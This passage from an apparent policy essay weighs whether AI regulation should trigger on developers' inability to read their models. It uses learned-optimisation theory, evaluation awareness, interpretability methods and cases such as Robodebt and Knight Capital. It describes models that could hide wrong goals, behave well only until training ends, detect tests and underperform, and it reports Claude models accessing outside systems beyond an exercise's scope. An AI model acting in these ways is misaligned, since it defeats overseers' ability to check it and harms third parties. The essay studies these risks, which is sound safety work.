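| Judge and colleagues | Developers' and regulators' | Whether the system meets the rules | Licensing, disclosure and other controls |

None of the four legal rules depends on whether developers understand their own system. Only the proposals consider developers, and those by Bathaee and by Judge and colleagues both consider them alongside other people. The legal rules protect a person affected by a decision, such as a patient, a benefits claimant, a passenger or a defendant, who needs a reason that somebody can check. A trigger based on developers' understanding would instead aim to identify systems that might behave in ways their makers did not foresee. The existing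 rules show that courts and legislatures are willing to attach consequences to a lack of understanding, but they are not precedents for testing whether developers understand their systems.

A legislature can't assume that a test of users' understanding would catch the same systems as a test of developers' understanding. If a network's own developers can't explain it, a French ministry using it probably can't explain the resulting decisions in detail either. But the same network might pass the American clinical test if its developers disclosed enough about its inputs, data, influential variables and performance. COMPAS shows that a court may also be unable to assess a program that its developers understand well.

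Tests of users' understanding are also easier to administer. An inspector can read the label a clinician sees, or the letter a claimant receives, and judge whether it contains the required information. It is much harder to tell from documents what a company's engineers understand about a model.

In the American clinical rule, Congress exempted software that clinicians can check, rather than making the FDA prove that clinicians couldn't understand a program. A developer who wants the exemption therefore has a reason to supply the information. A legislature could likewise write an opacity trigger that covers systems with learned parameters by default and exempts any system whose developers can show that they understand it.

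## Why would opacity matter for alignment?

An AI system that its developers can't read could be pursuing a goal they never intended, even if it has behaved well so far. Training rewards a model's behaviour regardless of what produces it, and several goals can produce the same behaviour in training. Developers who can't read the learned parameters can't tell which of those goals the model has learned, so a wrong goal can go unnoticed until conditions change. This is the main reason to base a trigger on what developers understand, rather than on what clinicians, officials or courts understand.

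### How training can leave the goal open

The theory comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans to find ones that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches through possible parameters, but the model it produces usually isn't one. An image classifier is more like a bottle cap, which keeps water in because somebody designed it to, without searching for anything. But training can also produce a network that searches for plans, and that network then has an objective of its own.

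If O_train is the goal that developers train on and O_learned is the goal inside the network, Hubinger and colleagues' account comes down to two lines:

θ* = the parameters θ whose behaviour π_θ scores highest on O_train

π_θ = the behaviour that scores highest on O_learned, given θ.

The training score depends only on how a network behaves. Two networks that behave identically in training get the same score even if they have learned different goals, so training does not favour either one.

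Their simplest example is an agent that earns a reward for reaching the door of a maze. Every door in training happens to be red, so an agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things earn the same reward. With a few numbers added, the example also shows how chance can decide which agent the developers get. Suppose the agent walks to whichever object has the highest score, where

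score = d × (1 if the object is a door, otherwise 0) + r × (1 if it is red, otherwise 0).

Training adjusts d and r until a red door scores 1. If the only other objects are grey walls, which always score 0, any d and r that add up to 1 will work. The loss is (1 − d − r)², which has the same slope in d as in r, so each training cycle changes both parameters by the same amount. The difference between them therefore stays at its random starting value.

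| Agent | d and r at the start | d and r after training | Score of a red door | Score of a blue door | Score of a red chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door-seeker | 0.3 and −0.1 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Red-seeker | −0.1 and 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The two agents have the same loss at every cycle and behave identically in every training maze. In a new maze with a blue door and a red chair, the door-seeker walks to the door and the red-seeker walks to the chair. The red-seeker still navigates mazes just as well. Hubinger and colleagues consider this combination dangerous because a system's abilities may carry over to new conditions when its goal does not.

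Anyone who looked at d and r could tell the agents apart, because both parameters are labelled. In a large network, representational opacity hides the learned goal, because nobody has labelled the parameters and one internal value may carry several features at once.

Putting blue doors in the training mazes would separate these two agents, but data that show which goal is rewarded aren't always enough. In another of Hubinger and colleagues' examples, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the agent is rewarded when the lamp lights up. The timing shows that the reward comes from the lamp. But an agent whose goal is to press buttons and an agent whose goal is to light lamps will both press the button as often as they can, so training that scores only their behaviour can't separate them.

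### How likely is a wrong goal?

Developers can train the learned goal more directly by writing the planning procedure by hand and training a separate component to predict the reward. Hubinger and colleagues think this would remove some causes of wrong goals. But the training data still wouldn't fully determine the component's predictions outside the training conditions, just as it didn't fully determine the score of a blue door.

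It is harder to say how often training produces a wrong goal, because counting the goals that fit the training environment gives no probabilities unless we also know which goals training favours. Hubinger and colleagues argue that when many goals fit equally well, far more of them are wrong than right, so most planning networks that do well in training will have a wrong one. The count alone doesn't show this. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, yet curve-fitting often predicts new points well because the methods favour some curves over others.

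Hubinger and colleagues offer reasons to think that training favours proxies, which are goals that merely accompany the intended one. A proxy can be simpler to represent, and it can save computation. They compare this with evolution, which favours organisms that reproduce. A child can avoid pain without working out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of having children twenty years later. On the other hand, a larger network may represent the intended goal more faithfully, though it is also more likely to become an optimiser. They acknowledge that nobody has a complete theory of when learned goals go wrong. Their argument shows that a system can succeed in training with a wrong goal, but not that wrong goals are common.

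### What might reveal the difference

A new opportunity can reveal that an AI has the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose goal is to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. It cleans well until it gets the chance to scatter the dust back onto the floor and sweep it up again.

Improving the system itself can have the same effect. Another of their robots aims to minimise the amount of stuff in existence, and it cleans well only because it wrongly treats removed dirt as destroyed. If the robot's picture of the world became more accurate, it would stop cleaning. A developer might therefore turn a useful system into a harmful one by making it more capable.

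The most troubling case is a model that has learned how training works. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a model could represent the training goal accurately without adopting it, and could also represent that training will modify it if it scores badly. Such a model would have a reason to score well whatever its own goal was. Its behaviour might change only once it had evidence that training was over.

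### Can tests stand in for reading?

A tester could put a blue door and a red chair in a maze and tell in one trial whether an agent seeks doors or red things, without inspecting its parameters. If 20 properties had always accompanied doors in training, 20 mazes would be enough to vary them one at a time, but someone would first have to think of all 20 properties.

According to *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), tests can show that a model lacks dangerous abilities only if the testers have considered every way it could cause harm and have got it to perform at its best. A model that fails the practice tasks must also be one that would fail the dangerous tasks they stand in for. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions when the danger is misuse by people, because experts can work out roughly what human attackers would try. They see no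 clear way to do so when the danger is a system acting on its own, because such a system might deliberately underperform or find methods that no human considered.

Barnett and Thiergart are writing about abilities, but a model's goals seem at least as hard to test. Testers can show that a model has an ability by getting it to do something once. To detect a wrong goal, they have to create the conditions under which that goal leads to different behaviour, and they don't know what those conditions are if they can't read the goal. Barnett and Thiergart still think tests are worth running. They want regulators to make developers state and justify the assumptions behind the tests, and to stop development if the justification is inadequate.

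Tests are even less informative if a model can recognise them, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Rost reports that frontier models detect safety evaluations with nearly 80% accuracy and adjust their outputs accordingly. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it classifies as real and in none that it classifies as tests, and that it classifies 80% of each kind correctly. It will misbehave in 0.2% of tests and 0.8% of real situations, so the real rate is four times the rate seen in tests. Testers would need about 1,500 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once. If the model classified 99% correctly, the real rate would be 99 times the test rate, and testers would need about 30,000 tests. This is a deliberately bad case, since the model never misbehaves when it detects a test, and an accuracy figure alone doesn't show that any model behaves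 this way.

Developers have trouble measuring evaluation awareness even in their own models. When the AI company Anthropic audited models in simulated deployments, it found signs in some runs that the model had recognised an evaluation. It took its main case studies from runs in which the model did not mention being evaluated, but it considers this far from enough to rule out subtler recognition. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Researchers can search for written remarks about being in a test, but to find recognition that the model never puts into words, they would have to rely on indirect signs in its behaviour or understand its internal states.

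Rost calls the problem adversarial opacity and argues that disclosure can't solve it. An evaluator with full access to a model's weights and training logs might still be unable to determine what it will do once people are using it, because its behaviour depends on whether it detects an evaluation. Rost is right that access isn't enough, but an evaluator who understood the weights could find the part of the network that separates tests from real use and work out what the model would do in each case. Testing a model is therefore not interchangeable with understanding its weights, and developers' inability to understand them matters more as models get better at recognising tests.

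### Misbehaviour in the logs

Several incidents in 2026 show how much people can learn about a model without reading its parameters. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise, which was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general-release models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs (21%) the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI reported this based on the model's behaviour.

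Four other incidents took longer to discover. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the written records of what the models did. That search missed a set of transcripts, and the company didn't discover the fourth incident, which happened in January, until August, while gathering records for an outside evaluator. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan, and found nothing else as serious.

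The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, even though the evidence was in a log that anyone at the company with access could have read. The delay happened because the company had a huge number of records and its search had missed some of them, not because the parameters were opaque.

Opacity matters more for explaining such incidents than for finding them. A model might attack a real system because it has classified the system as part of the simulation, or it might have evidence that the system is real and attack anyway. In its audits, Anthropic tries to make a similar distinction between a model that fails to recognise a harm and one that recognises it and proceeds. Clearer instructions or a better-isolated test might be enough to fix a mistake, but a model that recognised the harm and proceeded is misaligned. The log shows the same attack in both cases, and the model's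 written reasoning may not be enough to tell them apart.

### Finding a wrong goal and correcting it

Once a developer has read a maze agent's goal, correcting it is trivial. They could set r to 0 and d to 1, and the red-seeker would become a door-seeker. In a large network, a similar change could cause damage elsewhere, because parameters that affect the goal may also affect many other things.

The developer could instead retrain the model with blue doors and red chairs. But retraining also scores only behaviour, so it might remove the visible fault and leave a goal that differs from the intended one in some other way. Rost cites a study by Evan Hubinger and a different group of colleagues showing that deceptive behaviour can survive safety training. So a developer could discover a wrong goal, for instance by auditing the model for hidden goals, and still not know how to remove it.

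Opacity would matter even if developers couldn't edit an agent's goals, because discovering a wrong goal would still be useful. A company that knew its agent had a wrong goal could decline to release it, restrict its access to certain tools or require a person to approve its actions. A regulator could order any of these measures without knowing how to repair the model.

### Knowing the goal without knowing the move

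A system can be unpredictable without being opaque to its developers. The chess program's developers fully understand it because they wrote its search and its scoring formula, but they can't tell what it will play in a complicated position without doing the search.

But because they know what the program is searching for, they can predict a great deal about it. It will usually beat a weak player, and it will never do anything except move chess pieces. Nobody knows what the spam filter's 50 hidden units respond to, yet most people could correctly guess what it will do with an advertisement for "via6a". A regulator who judged opacity by how hard a system's outputs are to predict would therefore wrongly include the chess program and wrongly clear the filter.

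This also suggests that some internal facts matter more than others. Someone who knew that the maze agent headed for red things could predict that it would walk to a red chair without knowing how it planned its route, but understanding its route-planning perfectly wouldn't reveal where it would go. Developers might explain 99% of a network and still miss the part that matters most for alignment. A legislature could adopt a narrower trigger that applies when developers can't say what a system would pursue in unfamiliar conditions.

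That would work best if goals were located in an identifiable part of the network. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as having an explicitly represented objective, but they concede that it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for coherent goals. A language model's behaviour might come from thousands of separate habits triggered by different contexts. Its developers would then have to understand much of the network to know what it would pursue, and opacity about goals would be hard to separate from opacity about everything else. Hubinger and colleagues also point out that even a brick can be described as having the goal of behaving like a brick, so inferring a goal from the model's behaviour wouldn't settle what it would pursue.

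Some unpredictability would remain even if developers could fully read a model's parameters. Barnett and Thiergart observe that developers don't know what their systems will be able to do until they test them, and sometimes not even then. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, describing the prediction of a model's abilities before training as "a fun guessing game". At that stage the model has no learned parameters to read, so a law meant to apply before training would need a test other than opacity, such as planned training compute.

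### When the reassurance is limited ability

Anthropic's August risk report shows what developers rely on when they can't directly read a model's goals. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to have gone undetected. The last claim rests on experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to produce misaligned models, an analysis of the training processes and an alignment assessment.

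Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this case for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

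The review was fairly lightweight, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted parts of the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. If the veto influenced the reviewers, it would have led them to understate the danger, so it can't explain why they were more critical than Anthropic.

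Earlier assessments also relied partly on models' limited abilities. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR accepted that misaligned reasoning could have gone unnoticed in Claude Opus 4, but considered this unlikely, partly because the model's capabilities were limited. In its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic cited the model's limited reliability on complex tasks as part of its case that the model could not undermine the company's alignment assessment. Two months later, in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic treated opaque reasoning and secret keeping as relevant capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview. It judged the overall risk from that model very low but higher than for previous models, and wrote that it would need to speed up its work on mitigations to keep risks low.

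A rough formula shows where opacity and capability enter:

expected harm = P(misaligned) × P(nobody notices in time, if misaligned) × the harm the system could do.

Opacity raises the middle term, while capability raises the last term and can also raise the middle one if more capable models are better at recognising tests. Suppose the two probabilities are 10% and 50% for both the spam filter and the agent, but the filter could do $1,000 of damage and the agent $100 million. The expected harm is $50 for the filter and $5 million for the agent. These figures are invented, but they show why a trigger that ignores capability is a poor measure of risk: it would treat the two systems alike because they are equally opaque.

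Opacity still matters despite METR's review. If the main reason to think current models are safe is their limited capability, that reason will weaken as models improve, and developers will need better evidence about what goals their models pursue. Opacity makes that evidence hard to get. This favours a trigger like Tutt's, which combines opacity with danger, over one based on opacity alone.

### Neither necessary nor sufficient

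Opacity does not guarantee undetected misalignment. If the door-seeker's two parameters were hidden in a large unlabelled network, it would be as opaque as the red-seeker but would still have the intended goal. A tester could also expose the red-seeker by using a blue door, without reading its parameters.

A system can also be misaligned without being opaque. A programmer could write a chess formula that scores captures so highly that the program throws away winning positions to make them. The developers could read every weight in the formula, but they might not foresee this effect until the program lost a game that way.

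Opacity takes away one way of finding out whether a system is misaligned. The loss is small for a system like a spam filter, which people can test on as much ordinary mail as they like. It is much larger for an agent that can recognise tests, because its behaviour under observation may be poor evidence of what it does otherwise. Opacity can leave the developers of such an agent with no good way to rule out misalignment, even though it doesn't make misalignment likely.

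## Which dangers would an opacity trigger miss, and which harmless systems would it catch?

Two very costly failures of automation, one in Australia's welfare system and one on the American stock market, came from programs that people had written and could read. An opacity trigger would have covered neither program, but it would cover most spam filters. How much these mistakes in coverage count against the trigger depends on which harms a legislature wants to prevent.

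### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme known as Robodebt to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. According to the Federal Court of Australia in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the scheme divided a person's income from tax records evenly among the fortnights in a period and compared the result with what the person had declared for each fortnight. If the person didn't explain a discrepancy, the government claimed a debt.

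An invented case shows what goes wrong. A student works for ten fortnights, earns A$1,300 in each, and claims benefits only in the other 16 fortnights of the year, when she earns nothing. Averaging gives

13,000 / 26 = A$500 per fortnight.

If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150, the program calculates that she should have received (500 − 150) × 0.5 = A$175 less each fortnight. Over 16 fortnights, this adds up to a debt of A$2,800, though she owes nothing. The scheme could also add a 10% penalty.

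The people who built the scheme could follow this arithmetic. A royal commission's 2023 report described the automation as a "system of business rules" that would stay in place until people changed them, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) concludes that the algorithm was so simple that its harms were entirely predictable. In late 2014, government lawyers warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which bases benefits on what a person actually earns each fortnight. The proposal later put to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and wrongly said that no new legislation was needed, according to the commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) on the legal blog barnoldlaw.

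Automation spread the error to many more people. Officials had previously reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies a year by hand, and could ask employers for details before claiming a debt. From September 2016, the system sent 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, which was 76% of everyone whose case the online version had handled.

Through Robodebt, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It paid A$112 million in a first settlement. In June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia approved another of up to A$548.5 million, which also compensates some people bereaved by deaths connected to the debts. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed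 to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

Robodebt was opaque to the people it affected because the debt notices didn't explain how the program had calculated the debts. A rule like the French one, which requires a public body to explain an algorithm's decision to the person it affects, might have exposed the problem. A trigger based on developers' understanding would not have applied, even if it had covered hand-written programs.

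### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because it had installed conventional software incorrectly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

Knight used a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. The program still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter originally stopped Power Peg once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg.

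In July 2012 they wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched it on. A technician then failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. Orders carrying the flag activated Power Peg on that server, and it could no longer detect when an order was complete. Over 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The eventual loss averaged roughly $10 million per minute.

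Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. After trading began, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight's engineers could read every line of the program, but they didn't understand its behaviour quickly enough to stop it. Extending the trigger to hand-written software would probably not have helped, because before that morning Knight would have sincerely told a regulator that it understood its own program. The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring someone to double-check the installation could have averted the events.

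### Which failures are misalignment?

Robodebt did what its designers intended, and the fault was in the policy. Its failure therefore isn't a case of misalignment, which involves goals or behaviour that developers did not intend. Knight is harder to classify because nobody at the firm intended the trades. They count as misalignment if the term covers any unintended behaviour, but that definition also covers every software bug.

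Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define "misalignment" more narrowly in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to severe risks. They limit the term to cases in which an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. They use "knowing" very broadly, so that even an instinctive bias acquired in training can count. They call harm that a system causes without such knowledge a mistake, and they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to prevent most mistakes. Knight's trading program had no representation of what the firm wanted, so its failure was a mistake in this sense, and the double-check the SEC suggested is an ordinary engineering precaution against such failures.

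A trigger meant only for misalignment in the narrower sense can leave both cases to other laws.

### A planner with the wrong objective

A hand-written program that searches for the best plan according to a badly chosen formula is closer to what alignment researchers worry about. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an imaginary engineer, Alice, who writes a formula for a mobile robot. She wants the robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't anticipate lava, so her formula has no penalty for it. In one of the paper's simulations, the robot can detect lava directly but still drives through it because it is optimising Alice's formula.

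The same thing can happen in a city park. Suppose developers write a program for a delivery robot that lists every route, scores each one and picks the highest score, where

score = 100 − (number of paved squares) − 3 × (number of grass squares).

When developers test the robot, it can follow a winding path or cut across four squares of lawn. It follows the path, as they wanted. Later, gardeners turn those four squares into a flower bed.

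| Route | Paved squares | Grass squares | Flower-bed squares | Score as written | Score with a penalty of 20 per flower-bed square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 14 | 0 | 0 | 86 | 86 |
| Shortcut, before planting | 4 | 4 | 0 | 84 | 84 |
| Shortcut, after planting | 4 | 0 | 4 | 96 | 16 |

The robot now drives over the flowers because the formula has no penalty for damaging them. The developers understand every line of the program and could have worked this out by hand. But the formula shows only the terms it contains, so they would have noticed the missing penalty only if they had thought of flower beds. Testing in a park without flower beds couldn't have revealed it either, because the two formulas give identical scores there. A learned goal can go wrong in the same way, but here a person chose the wrong objective.

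The developers could add the penalty in a minute, which is an advantage over a large network whose goal nobody can locate. But the next problem might be wet cement or a picnic blanket. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) says that designers usually make this sort of repair, adjusting the formula by hand to steer an agent away from each unwanted behaviour, and that an extensive definition of side effects is "difficult at best". A standard penalty for any unlisted surface would protect the flowers and the cement, but it wouldn't stop the robot from blocking a wheelchair.

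Researchers can measure this kind of failure by scoring an agent on something its objective omits. One environment in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) rewards an agent only for reaching a goal, and a box stands in the way. A separate performance measure also subtracts 5 points if the agent leaves the box against a wall and 10 if it leaves the box in a corner, where nobody can move it back.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require listing every hazard. The robot treats the written formula as evidence of what its designer wanted, given the places the designer had in mind. Both formulas for the park would have produced the same behaviour in testing, so the robot should give them equal probability. The shortcut then has an average score of (96 + 16) / 2 = 56, below the path's 86, so the robot keeps to the path. Their own robot is more cautious, because it also avoids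 risk when it is uncertain about the objective. The remedy makes a planner safer but doesn't make its code easier to read.

A real delivery robot would probably use a neural network to tell paving from grass in camera images. An opacity trigger would then cover the robot because of that network, but the robot's fault is that its formula omits flower beds. The formula would still omit them even if the developers understood the network perfectly.

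### Misuse of a model that developers understand

Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user deliberately instructing an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. This can happen even when nothing in the model is hidden. Suppose a company could explain every parameter of a model that was very good at breaking into computer networks. A criminal who gained access could still use it to attack a hospital.

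Google DeepMind's approach to misuse starts by testing whether a model can cause severe harm. If it can, the company restricts access to the model, monitors its use, trains it to refuse harmful requests and protects its weights from theft. A law modeled on this approach would be triggered by a model's capabilities, regardless of how well its developer understood it.

Understanding the model might help the company remove the dangerous ability. Shah and colleagues call this the ideal solution, though they say it has so far remained technically elusive and might also remove too many useful abilities. But an opacity trigger would release the company from oversight once it understood the model, whether or not it had removed the dangerous ability. A thief might also use the same knowledge to find and alter the parameters that made the model refuse.

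Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that a future AI with general intelligence could pose a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse even if it were aligned. They also think that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase this risk, though techniques that don't are possible in principle. If they are right, some alignment work will reduce the risk that an opacity trigger is meant to address but increase the risk of misuse, which the trigger would miss.

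### Opaque systems that do little harm

The trigger catches harmless systems more often than it misses dangerous ones. The small spam filter is opaque, but the worst it can normally do is put a message in the wrong folder, where the owner can find it and move it back.

A phone keyboard that predicts the next word may also use a neural network its developers can't read. It offers a few suggestions, and the user sees a bad one before anything happens. The keyboard can't send the message by itself.

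Learned components of weather models need more care, because a badly wrong storm forecast can lead to deaths. A network that approximates how clouds behave might do poorly in conditions that were rare in its training data. But it outputs only a few physical quantities for each cell of a grid, and meteorologists can compare the resulting forecast with the weather every day. Its errors are accidental, since it doesn't carry out plans or send messages. Forecasters should still test such a network thoroughly, but there is little reason for a law about misaligned systems to cover it.

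These systems pose little alignment risk because they produce narrow outputs that people can check against plentiful evidence, and they don't choose long sequences of actions. A regulator could establish all of this without examining the models' internals.

Some people in the industry already choose between readable and opaque models according to the stakes. Rachael Greaves, chief executive of Castlepoint Systems, told an Australian Senate inquiry that her company uses explainable AI but might use a black box if its work were in culture, media and the arts, where being unable to explain results would matter less (Parliament of Australia, *Automated decision-making*). The company was much stricter about regulatory decisions because it thought people would find it harder to contest a result that nobody could trace.

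### Screening 10,000 systems

Invented figures can illustrate both kinds of error. Suppose a country has 10,000 automated systems, of which 6,000 use neural networks that their developers can't explain. Only 20 of the 10,000 pose a serious alignment risk, of which 19 are opaque and one is a powerful hand-written planner with a bad objective. An opacity trigger would miss the planner and catch 5,981 systems that pose no serious alignment risk.

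An opacity trigger catches 19 of the 20 risky systems, or 95%. This looks impressive, but the share of covered systems that are risky is only

19 / 6,000 = 0.32%.

The regulator would oversee 5,981 systems that posed no serious alignment risk. About 0.32% of the systems under oversight would be risky, compared with 0.2% if the regulator had picked systems at random, so the trigger would be less than 1.6 times as good as chance. No trigger that covers 60% of all systems could do much better, because catching all 20 risky systems would raise the share only to 0.33%.

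The trigger could also include a capability condition, such as the ability to carry out long tasks on a computer without help. Suppose 110 systems meet this condition, 100 of them opaque and 10 readable. The opaque systems include 18 of the risky ones, and the readable ones include the planner. The capability condition misses one risky system, which is opaque.

| Trigger | Systems covered | Risky systems caught | Share of risky systems caught | Share of covered systems that are risky |
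|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity | 6,000 | 19 | 95% | 0.3% |
| Opacity and capability | 100 | 18 | 90% | 18% |
| Capability alone | 110 | 19 | 95% | 17% |

Requiring capability as well as opacity reduces the number of covered systems by a factor of 60 and misses one risky system that opacity alone would catch. If a proper review takes an inspector two weeks, reviewing all the opaque systems would take 12,000 weeks, or more than 630 for each risky system found. Reviewing only the capable ones would take 200 weeks, or about 11 for each risky system found.

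Requiring opacity as well as capability achieves much less. It spares the regulator ten reviews, including the planner's. This result assumes that nearly all capable systems are opaque, which seems realistic for today's language models. The opacity requirement would be more useful if many capable systems were readable and their developers had used that readability to rule out bad goals.

A defender of the trigger could accept that few of the systems it covers are risky, provided coverage imposed very little on developers. Doctors use cheap screening tests that are wrong about most of the people they flag, then give those people a better test. A law could similarly ask the developers of all 6,000 opaque systems to fill in a short form and reserve full reviews for a few. But the regulator would need a criterion other than opacity to choose which systems to review in full.

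### Should an alignment law catch every software failure?

Defenders of an opacity trigger have a good reply to Robodebt and Knight. A law about alignment risk doesn't have to prevent every harmful program, just as a law about aircraft doesn't have to prevent car crashes. If Judge and colleagues are right that nobody can directly audit deep-learning systems, that is a reason to treat those systems separately from conventional software. iTnews reported that the Robodebt royal commission warned that failures of more complex AI could be even more disastrous, partly because it would be harder to work out where and how they had happened.

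Other laws did apply to both cases. Robodebt was unlawful because social security law required the government to use actual fortnightly income, whatever technology it used. Knight paid $12 million in the SEC's first enforcement of a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access. The rule applied to the firm's controls whether its software was learned or hand-written.

However, those laws didn't prevent the harm. Australian officials kept Robodebt going for years despite legal advice against averaging and numerous tribunal decisions rejecting it. Less than five months before Knight's loss, its chief executive had signed the annual certificate that the market rule required, but the certificate was defective. These failures are a reason for better supervision of automated systems in general, which an opacity trigger wouldn't provide.

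The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions of any kind, and a body with the power to audit them. Under the framework, agencies would publish their business rules and algorithms for experts to examine. Some protection already exists. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) tells officials that a system needs express authority in legislation before it can make an administrative decision under that legislation. But when Kate Chaney MP introduced a private member's bill on automated decisions in September 2026, she pointed out that the recommended framework still didn't exist. The government has asked its Attorney-General to develop one, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Before a legislature leaves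 readable systems to other laws, it should check that those laws exist.

The reply is weaker for the planner, because an alignment law is meant to cover capable systems that pursue the wrong objective. Defenders can fairly answer that such planners are rare among the most capable systems, and that developers can correct them once they notice the fault. For misuse, the reply works only if a separate law covers dangerous capabilities. That law would already cover many of the models most likely to pose a serious alignment risk, so the opacity trigger would add less.

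Narrowing the law's purpose also makes its over-inclusion harder to justify. A regulator trying to prevent software failures in general might have some reason to examine a spam filter that loses important messages, but a regulator looking for systems that may be pursuing goals of their own has almost no reason to do so.

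## How much of a learned model can its developers now read?

Developers can now identify many of the concepts a large language model represents internally, and they can sometimes trace how those concepts lead to a particular answer. They can fully explain only a few simple behaviours, in small models trained to be readable. Most of this progress has come from studying the activations that particular inputs produce. The learned parameters of an ordinary model are much harder to read, and OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls them "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher".

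### Sparse autoencoders

Each number in a language model's activations usually mixes several features, because superposition lets a layer represent more features than it has dimensions. To separate the features, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes an early use of this method on language models.

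Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record the state x of one layer at every token. From each state, the autoencoder computes a strength z for each of n features and replaces negative results with zero. It then tries to rebuild the state as a weighted sum of feature directions:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ.

Each d is the direction of one feature, and b is a constant offset. Nobody specifies the features in advance. Training adjusts the directions, and the way the autoencoder computes the strengths, to minimise

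L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ).

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real state and the rebuilt one. The second is a sparsity penalty, which favours explanations that use few features, and λ sets its weight. The directions have to keep a fixed length because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by lengthening them and reducing the strengths.

The two-unit layer that tracked money, urgency and French shows why the penalty matters. For an urgent e-mail about money, the layer's state is (0.5, 0.87), the sum of the money and urgency directions. But because the three directions add to zero, strengths of 2 for money, 2 for urgency and 1 for French give the same state. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for the correct description and 0.5 for the wrong one, so training favours the correct one.

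The penalty also tends to make the autoencoder underestimate features that are present. If the autoencoder sets money and urgency to 0.9 instead of 1, the reconstruction error rises to 0.01 but the penalty falls to 0.18, so the total loss drops from 0.2 to 0.19. A variant called TopK avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) uses TopK on a network trained on recordings of brain activity.

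The features still need labels. Researchers usually collect the passages in which a feature is most active and ask a language model what those passages have in common. They then score the label by checking whether a language model can use it to pick out the words on which the feature is active.

### Plausible features in untrained networks

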